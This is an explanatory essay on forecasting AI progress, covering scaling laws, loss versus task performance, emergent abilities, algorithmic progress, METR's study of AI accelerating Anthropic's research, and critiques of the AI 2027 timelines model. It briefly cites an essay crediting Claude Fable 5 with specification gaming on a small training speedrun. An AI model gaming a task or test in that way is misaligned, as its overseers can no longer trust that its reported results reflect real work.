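Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. On their fit, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a fuller formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

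L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible term, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Some of that loss must come from unpredictability in the text itself, since nobody can always guess the next word, but the fit doesn't show how much.

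The 2020 fit implied that developers should use most of any extra compute to train larger models. Hoffmann's team concluded that they should increase parameters and data at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to test this. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher used a similar amount of compute, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Their formula gives a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on most tasks. Developers who had followed the 2020 fit had built models too large for their data, even though the fit looked excellent.

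With ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data, which takes a hundred times the compute, the formula gives a loss of 1.81. The part of the loss above E halves, from 0.25 to 0.12. This is a precise prediction about average error, but a forecaster can't tell from it which tasks become possible. Suppose one token in a thousand takes hard reasoning to predict, and the probability the model gives to the correct token in those cases rises from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss falls by only 0.001 × ln 90, or 0.0045, so a very large improvement in reasoning would hardly show on a chart of loss.

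Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to track loss. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models and argues that progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, replied that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the chart, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. This prediction names no task, so almost any impressive result would fit it, and it would hardly count as a test in Popper's sense.

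### From error to task performance

Forecasting an ability requires a second link, from loss or compute to success on tasks. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) showed that such forecasts can work. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models that had used at most a thousandth of the compute. It assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) falls as a power of compute, and the prediction was close. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, which a forecaster would most like to know about. Small models almost never solve such problems, so there is very little to extrapolate from.

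The same report describes a task where extrapolation would have failed. In "hindsight neglect", a model reads about someone who took a bet and has to judge whether the decision was right, given the odds. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, apparently because they judged the bet by how it turned out. But GPT-4 got nearly every question right.

How often does the second link hold? Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study and checked whether performance followed a simple curve in the loss:

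y = a × e^(cx) + b

Here x is the loss and y is the score. Only 18 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend.

Small changes to the set-up also mattered. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on code instead of web text, the training data that had looked better for one task now looked worse. They then compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one team's models improved steadily while the other's got better and then worse. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, one team found no trend, but only because its models had very similar losses.

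Another reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict is that they depend on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers, as well as how much it gives the right one. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 will choose it if the three wrong answers get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, but not if one of them gets 0.5.

Suppose she thinks a larger model has a 0.9 chance of passing a test if the task scales predictably, and 0.4 if it doesn't. With a 39% chance of predictable scaling, her forecast is 0.39 × 0.9 + 0.61 × 0.4, or about 0.6. She could reasonably go higher if she has seen a smooth trend on this very task, with the same set-up and a wide range of losses. The 39% also comes from fairly small models, and some of the tasks without a trend may have been too hard for them.

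Later work is more encouraging about the condition that loss corresponds to ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that this holds as long as the pretraining data stay the same, even if developers change the model's size, its architecture or the way it splits text into tokens. But developers keep changing the data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on each combination of public data and model design from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. If the same is true of large models, the condition fails under the changes that have contributed most to progress.

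Pretraining loss also misses whatever a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but objects to using it alone as a limit on development. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. His case rests partly on OpenAI's own models, scored on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

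| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A forecaster going by loss alone would have ranked GPT-4.5 first, but it came third. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. If so, a low loss is decent evidence that a model is capable, while a high loss is weak evidence that it isn't.

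Loss predicts capability better within one company and one year. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's essay, gives figures for seven Claude models from June to November 2026, three of them unreleased. A straight line fitted to these figures predicts a model's capability score from its loss with a typical error of about 2 points, where the scores span 16 points. However, later models generally had both lower losses and more time for other improvements, so the release date might have predicted the scores nearly as well. Two models with almost the same loss, an unreleased one from August and the later Claude Fable 5.2, differed by 3.6 points in capability score.

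### The dispute over sudden abilities

Some abilities seem to appear without warning. Wei, Tay and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Arithmetic was one of their examples. A 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got fewer than 10% of three-digit additions right, while the full 175-billion-parameter model got about 80%.

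Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. An exact-match score gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they instead measured how much of each answer was wrong, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, one of them exact match.

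The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a task has 20 steps, a model must get every one right, and errors are independent, then the chance of success is the per-step accuracy raised to the 20th power:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.85 | 4% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Steady progress in per-step accuracy from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the final score sharply, from about 1% to 36%. A small test can hide the early part of that progress. On 50 such tasks, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.80 has a 56% chance of scoring zero, and a model with an accuracy of 0.50 is almost certain to score zero. A zero therefore favors the hypothesis that the model is far from having the ability over the hypothesis that it is getting close by less than 2 to 1, which is only weak evidence that the ability is far off.

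This shows that a sudden jump in a score doesn't require a sudden change in the model. The jump is still real for an employer, who wants finished projects and has no use for nineteen correct steps out of twenty. To predict when the jump will come, the forecaster also has to measure per-step accuracy in models that still fail the whole task, and know how it will improve. If the error per step has halved with each tenfold increase in compute, from 0.20 to 0.10 to 0.05, she can predict an error of 0.025 after the next increase, and therefore a 60% success rate on the twenty-step task.

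She also has to know what the steps are. Real projects don't divide into 20 equal parts, and a good programmer goes back and fixes mistakes. An AI agent that errs on 5% of steps but repairs half of its errors would complete a 20-step project 60% of the time, rather than 36%. Errors may also cluster, because a bad design chosen in the first week can spoil everything built on it. For month-long projects, nobody has measured these quantities well enough to predict a threshold.

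*Small-Scale Experiments* notes that well-chosen measures remove some, but not all, of the irregularity. On some tasks, even a continuous measure stays at chance level until the loss falls below a threshold. Schaeffer's argument is a good reason for forecasters to look for early signs of progress under a finer measure, but if they find none, the ability may still appear abruptly.

### What a scaling law adds to a time trend

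Ho and colleagues made their forecast by extending a line through time on their capability scale. They acknowledge that the forecast leaves out what drives the trend, so they can't say how a change in the drivers would alter it. A scaling law relates loss to one of its causes, so a forecaster can use it to make a conditional forecast, such as what would happen to loss if a chip shortage halved the growth of compute. Sarma and colleagues see real predictive value in compute trends because these trends follow from the economics of hardware, which people understand much better than they understand AI.

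A conditional forecast is useful only if the forecaster also knows the other inputs. The most important is algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. On a chart of capability against compute, a better method shifts the whole curve left.

Estimates of the rate differ enormously. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) contrasts the standard estimate for pretraining from 2012 to 2023, about threefold a year, with its own of 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. The higher estimate includes later stages of training and concerns how cheaply developers can match what others have already achieved. If Patel and Han's two factors multiply, their small models improved by only about 1.9-fold a year. Suppose some ability would take 10^27 operations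 with today's methods. The rates imply very different requirements two years from now:

| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed in two years |
|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 2.8 × 10^26 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^23 |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 1,000, so a forecaster who knew exactly how much compute companies would have in 2028 could still be wrong by years about when the ability would appear.

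Kaplan's essay gives further reason to doubt forecasts based on compute alone. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Faisal notes that outsiders had generally assumed much more. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run. A forecaster who expects the next major ability only after a run of 10^27 operations might therefore see it earlier than expected.

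Overestimating growth in compute also leads a forecaster to underestimate past algorithmic progress. Suppose effective compute, meaning actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, has grown tenfold a year. If she believes actual compute grew fourfold, she credits algorithms with the remaining 2.5-fold gain. If actual compute only doubled, algorithms account for a fivefold gain. Both accounts fit the same time trend, but they imply different rates of progress if actual compute stopped growing. Measured in doublings, effective compute would grow at 40% of its old pace on the first account and at 70% on the second. If growth in time horizons slowed in proportion, the two doublings from a 40-hour horizon to a working month would take about 18 months on the first account and 10 on the second, instead of 7 at the recent pace. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms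 supply perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress, which is closer to the second account.

Even 70% may be too high, because compute and algorithms aren't separate causes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) began with an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The main innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain when tested in small models. One explanation is that some innovations help large models far more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites that paper's comparison of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 28 times at 10^17, so its advantage roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute.

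If compute stopped growing, gains of this kind would stop growing too. Researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to new methods, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that scale dependence would slow progress driven by software alone. But he guesses that the effect is small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic gains every few months, at close to their current scale. He has asked them to publish the data that would settle this. In the meantime, a company's total compute is probably a better guide than the size of its largest run, though public figures for either are scarce.

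### Loss in place of compute

Loss reflects both compute and pretraining methods, so it avoids some of these difficulties. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Capability indexes did not speed up to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), so a forecaster can't infer an equal speedup in ability from the faster fall in loss.

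The break may also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commentator argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI's sample of test data is small.

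If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but the faster pace could continue if AI has permanently sped up the company's research. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026. The company would reach 0.70, the top of Pachocki's range, around February 2027 at the recent pace, or in the spring of 2028 at the older one.

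## Designing experiments that separate rival hypotheses

A cleared backlog at OpenAI and a lasting speed-up from AI would both have made the company's loss fall faster in 2026. The commentator gw calls the backlog "the null hypothesis to beat". A forecaster can't separate the two hypotheses by studying the same loss curve more closely, so she needs an experiment whose outcomes have clearly different probabilities under each.

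The larger hypothesis behind this dispute is that AI will soon automate AI research. A testable version is that by the end of 2028 a leading AI company could dismiss its human researchers without slowing its research. The main rival hypothesis is that AI will by then make researchers faster but still depend on their judgement.

Some impressive figures do little to separate rival hypotheses. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers' daily code output reached eight times its earlier level in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Models that only typed what engineers had already designed could also produce such a rise.

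### Expected information

Suppose the forecaster gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and can pay for one of two studies. The first checks whether engineers' code output rises again next year. In the second, an AI agent works on an unpublished research question, and experts say whether they would accept the resulting paper. She thinks acceptance has only a 0.5 probability even if the hypothesis is true, because next year's model could fail and its successor succeed in 2028.

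| | Code output rises | Experts accept the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the hypothesis is true | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Probability if it is false | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| Her credence after a yes | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Her credence after a no | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Average change in her credence | 0.025 | 0.20 |

The last row gives the average size of the change in her credence, weighted by how likely she thinks each change is. For a prior p, it equals 2p(1 − p) times the gap between the two probabilities at the top of the column. The gap is 0.05 for the code study and 0.4 for the paper, so she should expect the paper to change her credence much more. Her expected credence after either one is still p, though, because the possible rises and falls cancel out on average.

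Statisticians usually measure uncertainty by entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when the probability p is 0.5 and zero when p is 0 or 1. Expected information is the average drop in entropy, which is 0.15 bits for the paper and 0.007 bits for the code.

A very large likelihood ratio doesn't make an experiment worth running if the outcome that would produce it is very unlikely. Suppose the chance that an AI agent working alone makes a prize-winning discovery next year is 0.02 if the hypothesis is true and 0.0002 if it is false. The discovery would favor the hypothesis by 100 to 1, but waiting to see whether it happens would change a researcher's credence in the hypothesis by at most about 0.01 on average.

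### Asking models to invent a method they had not seen

In a more informative test, an experimenter would ask models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen. The experimenter would give the models a budget for experiments and compare the gains from the two methods.

A model couldn't succeed at this task by remembering the answer. If it failed, the reason couldn't be that the task was impossible, since people had already done it. But the human method would be a demanding standard, because researchers publish the ideas that worked. Another good team with the same question and budget might also have fallen well short.

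The same test would not work for newer models that had learned of the method in training, because they would only have to remember and implement it instead of inventing it. Suppose a model that hasn't seen the method has a 0.4 chance of matching it if the automation hypothesis is true and a 0.05 chance if it is false. A success then favors the hypothesis by 8 to 1. If knowing the method raises those chances to 0.9 and 0.75, a success favors it by only 1.2 to 1.

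With the same numbers, a failure counts against the hypothesis by 1.6 to 1 for a model that hasn't seen the method and 2.5 to 1 for one that has. The larger figure holds only if the model knows the full method, not just the rough idea. To test invention in newer models, the experimenter would need another method that isn't in their training data.

Cutting off internet access doesn't solve this problem, since models keep what they learned in training. The AI company Prime Intellect cut off its agents' access in a set of training experiments because agents in earlier runs might have focused too much on existing proposals. Newer models differed greatly in how well they chose and ran experiments, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

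Performance on another small task looked better. The essay *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* credits Claude Fable 5, one of the models Prime Intellect tested, with state-of-the-art results at training a small image classifier quickly. But skilful tuning of known methods could also produce such a record.

### Letting the original researchers grade the work

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took their questions from two papers that were not yet public, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when data in tables have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's two papers as if they were submissions to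 a leading conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agent's early ideas resembled the authors' ideas, but it dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small and unconvincing tests. It finished each project with more than half of its model credits unspent. On the personas question, it had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Its own AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the agent responded mostly by adding caveats.

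Before the experiment, twelve collaborators gave a median probability of 30% to a weak acceptance or better, which matches the overall probability in the example above. In that example, a rejection counts against the hypothesis by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1, and two independent rejections would count against it by 3.2 to 1. The two rejections here were not independent, because both came from the same model and set-up, so the right figure is between 1.8 and 3.2 to 1. A credence of 0.5 would fall to between 0.24 and 0.36.

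A forecaster who recorded only the rejections would miss the evidence on the other side. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve. Instead, it repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering the research required.

The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and each had already chosen a different way to answer the question. Both facts make rejection more likely regardless of a paper's quality, but the scores were so low that the outcome probably wasn't close. A second run on one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

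Blind review at a conference would remove that bias but add a lot of noise. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances, so an announced acceptance would be fairly likely under either hypothesis.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

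Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of a working company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

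METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

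This study was observational and could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company working without AI. METR could still rule out some explanations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

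In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist proposes reinforcement learning as a rival cause, pointing out that OpenAI's progress on the public index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic had no such break until late 2025. That break was about the same size, so it could reflect the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. If a twofold break had a probability of 0.6 with AI as the main cause and 0.5 with late reinforcement learning as the main cause, the break itself would favor AI by only 1.2 to 1.

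The shape of the curve is open to dispute too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fit quite well. Hiring may have contributed. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, one as the biggest factor.

### Updating on evidence that outsiders can't see

METR's attribution of the twofold pace to AI matters more for the automation hypothesis than the pace itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the attribution. Readers can't assess those reasons, but they can treat METR's conclusion as testimony. The relevant likelihoods are then the chances that METR would attribute the pace to AI if AI were the main cause and if AI were not.

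Suppose the probability that METR concludes AI is the main cause is 0.8 if it is and 0.3 if it isn't. That conclusion then favors AI as the main cause by about 2.7 to 1 and raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.73. With a 0.3 chance of a false alarm, the ratio can't exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3, even if METR's staff saw documents that would have convinced anybody.

The chance of a false alarm should depend on METR's record of reliability, which is good. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and agreed with its conclusion, but called the evidence inadequate, noting for example that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also reported a result it had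 not been looking for. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

METR called much of the redacted evidence ambiguous, and one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation appears in the public report only as a redacted "non-AI factor". Readers therefore know that a rival explanation exists but can't test it. A false-alarm rate of 0.3 seems about right for a guess that METR itself considered very uncertain, and 0.05 would be much too low.

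An outside reviewer's account is stronger evidence than a company's own summary. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

Repeating METR's finding adds no evidence for it. AP (2026) reported the finding on the day it appeared, and within a week several forecasters had shortened their timelines because of it, but all of them relied on METR. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. In the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November 2026 was less than 4%. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched 1.7, and the median arrival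 date of their "Superhuman AI Researcher" became February 2027. This treats METR's attribution as certain. It also relies on a model in which the result had been so unlikely, and they looked for what was wrong with the model without reaching a firm answer. A reader whose credence in the attribution is 0.73 should shorten their timelines by less.

### Whether the findings conflict

Kirgis's team tested whether AI could do research alone, while METR measured the pace of a company where people and AI work together. Both findings could be right if agents do the engineering and people choose what to try. It is less clear whether the numbers are consistent with people making those choices.

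Cotra's reasoning makes it possible to check whether AI could double the pace of progress without extra compute. Suppose compute supplied 40% of progress at the old pace and better software 60%. For the total to double, software progress has to be (2 − 0.4)/0.6, or about 2.7 times as fast. If researchers' labor and computing for experiments matter equally for finding better software, labor has to speed up by the square of that, about sevenfold. A team can work seven times as fast only if the work that AI can't speed up took at most a seventh of its time before.

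| Overall pace, if AI caused the whole increase | Software progress | Researchers' labor | Largest share of old work that AI leaves as slow as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 36% |
| 2 times | 2.7 times | 7.1 times | 14% |

The agents in Kirgis's study failed at choosing data, recognizing dead ends and deciding when a question had been answered. These tasks could well have taken a third of a researcher's time, but it is harder to believe that they took only 14%. Cotra's own estimate is a labor speed-up of perhaps tenfold, because easy ideas run out sooner at a faster pace, and a tenfold speed-up would leave only 10% of the researcher's time for these tasks.

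The findings don't contradict each other, but together they favor the lower estimates of the speed-up, or a smaller role for AI in it. The higher estimates could still be right if agents judge better when a person steers them, if Anthropic's unreleased models are stronger than the ones that failed, or if much of a company's progress comes from improving fixed scores rather than from open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of it does.

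Even a tenfold speed-up in labor would not show whether AI could do the remaining tenth of the work. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the finding strongly supports earlier automation but only moderately supports the claim that progress would then keep accelerating. He argues that a doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments already holds back all progress, but that the shortage could still matter later.

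### What to look for in 2027

The most useful result would come from a larger and fairer version of Kirgis's experiment. In late 2027, agents could work alone on 20 unpublished research questions, while human researchers worked on the same questions with the same budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers would grade both sets without knowing which were which. At $3,000 per question, the agents' model credits would cost $60,000, probably less than the experts' time. The agents would pass if these graders accepted their papers at least as often as the human ones.

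A separate measurement could help explain Anthropic's speed-up. If the speed-up was a single gain from reinforcement learning, the company's capability score should keep rising in a straight line. If AI is driving progress, and better models help more, the line should steepen again. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) notes an internal Anthropic model with a score of 186.3 in early December 2026. dprkay puts the slope of the recent trend at 29 points a year, and at that pace the best model would score about 215 a year later. At one and a half times that pace, it would score about 230.

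With invented but reasonable probabilities, the two results bear on three hypotheses:

| | Agents match people in blind grading | Score reaches 230 by December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could replace researchers by the end of 2028 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| AI is the main cause of the speed-up but couldn't replace them by then | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| The speed-up was mostly a single gain from reinforcement learning | 0.05 | 0.1 |

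A score of 230 would favor AI as the main cause over a single gain from reinforcement learning by at least 4 to 1, and anyone could see this without the redacted evidence. But it would favor full automation over faster human researchers by only 1.5 to 1. If the agents succeeded in blind grading, that would favor full automation over either rival by 10 to 1. If they failed, that would count against full automation by only 1.9 to 1, since they would still have a year to improve.

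## Building a dated forecast for a capability not yet observed

No AI system can yet replace a company's researchers, so anyone who wants a date for that has to infer it from something measurable now. Most forecasters pick a quantity such as the time horizon, estimate how fast it is growing, and decide what value it must reach before the new capability arrives. They then allow for the difference between tests and real work, and run a simulation to see how wide a range of dates the uncertain inputs produce.

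### From a horizon to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the wait is:

months = doubling time × log₂(threshold × gap / current horizon)

The gap is the factor by which the test overstates the horizon on real work. The simplest case sets it to 1 and starts from 16 hours, METR's minimum figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
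|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |

The current horizon and the doubling time come from measurements, though the forecaster has to judge whether the recent pace or the older one will continue. The wording of the running claim about month-long projects sets the threshold, but nobody knows what horizon would be enough for a claim such as "AI could replace a company's programmers." In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's account of its own forecasting model, Daniel Kokotajlo asks whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed. Those thresholds are about ten doublings apart, which would take three years at the recent pace and six at the older one.

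The estimate of the gap rests partly on data, but the data conflict. Naam's comparison put the gap at a factor of 33 for OpenAI, while Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on AI companies' internal tasks are only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. The same essay estimates that horizons on software tasks that are easy to check are around 20 times longer than on the suite. AIs might therefore be able to complete a month-long project with good automatic tests well before an ordinary project of the same length.

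### Simulating the uncertain inputs

Suppose a forecaster's middle estimates are a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and a sevenfold gap. A working month is then 6.2 doublings away, which would take 31 months and gives a forecast of November 2028. Her 80% intervals are 8 to 32 hours for the April 2026 horizon, 3.6 to 7 months for the average doubling time, and 1.5-fold to 33-fold for the gap.

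In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, calculates the arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. When each of these inputs follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 84% of the draws give an arrival date before the end of 2029.

All those draws assume that growth continues. The AI Futures Project mentions a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. Horizons have been growing for about seven years, and the simplest formula that fits the rule gives a chance of 7/(7 + 3.7), or 65%, that they will keep growing for the 3.7 years to the deadline. If she rounds this to 0.7 and assumes that the claim fails if growth stops sooner, her probability is 0.7 × 0.84, or 59%, with the largest reduction coming from the 0.7 that she had to supply herself.

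### Using the brain as a threshold

Earlier forecasters had no benchmark trend to extend, so many used the human brain's computing power as their threshold. Hans Moravec estimated how many operations the brain performs per second, and predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain. She measured this in effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms. Her median date for AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution was 2050. Davidson later built a model with a similar threshold in which AI also speeds up its own development. It gave 2040 with his original inputs. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with updated inputs the model gives the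 late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project thinks this approach has a surprisingly good track record, citing two predictions made about 25 years ago: Ray Kurzweil's date of 2029 and Shane Legg's even odds by 2028. That judgment seems premature, since neither date has arrived and Moravec's first predicted date passed without human-level AI. Forecasters also had no good way to check a brain-based threshold against what AI systems could do, which is the main reason to prefer benchmarks now that they exist.

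### The AI 2027 model and its critics

The best-known forecast based on time horizons accompanied *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their medians were somewhat later. The forecast was for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply.

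In its simpler version, the model began with a 15-minute horizon at 80% success that doubled in 4.5 months. Eli Lifland put the threshold at ten years, and his co-forecaster put it at a month and a half. They gave a little under half the weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time for all future doublings is then finite:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months

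The curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal pointed out that this date doesn't depend on the starting horizon. The curve takes 37 months to reach ten working years from a 15-minute horizon, and only 44 months from one a million times shorter, less than a thousandth of a second. The original simulations also treated the starting horizon and the 10% as known exactly.

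The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a reasonable defence of the curve, and it means that changing one input without the other changes the theory of AI progress as well as the starting point.

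titotal found a plainer mistake by running the model backwards. The model assumed that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 at the start and would speed it up by 8.5 once the superhuman coder arrived. In 2022 the factor should have been about 1, but the code implied 0.6, as if AI had been slowing research down. Lifland had meant to interpolate the excess over 1, which gives a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code interpolated the whole factor and gave 3.06.

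Fixing this bug alone moved the median date nine months later. With the other corrections, most of which came from the critics titotal and Peter Johnson, Lifland's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Almost all of the change came from correcting the model rather than from new facts about AI.

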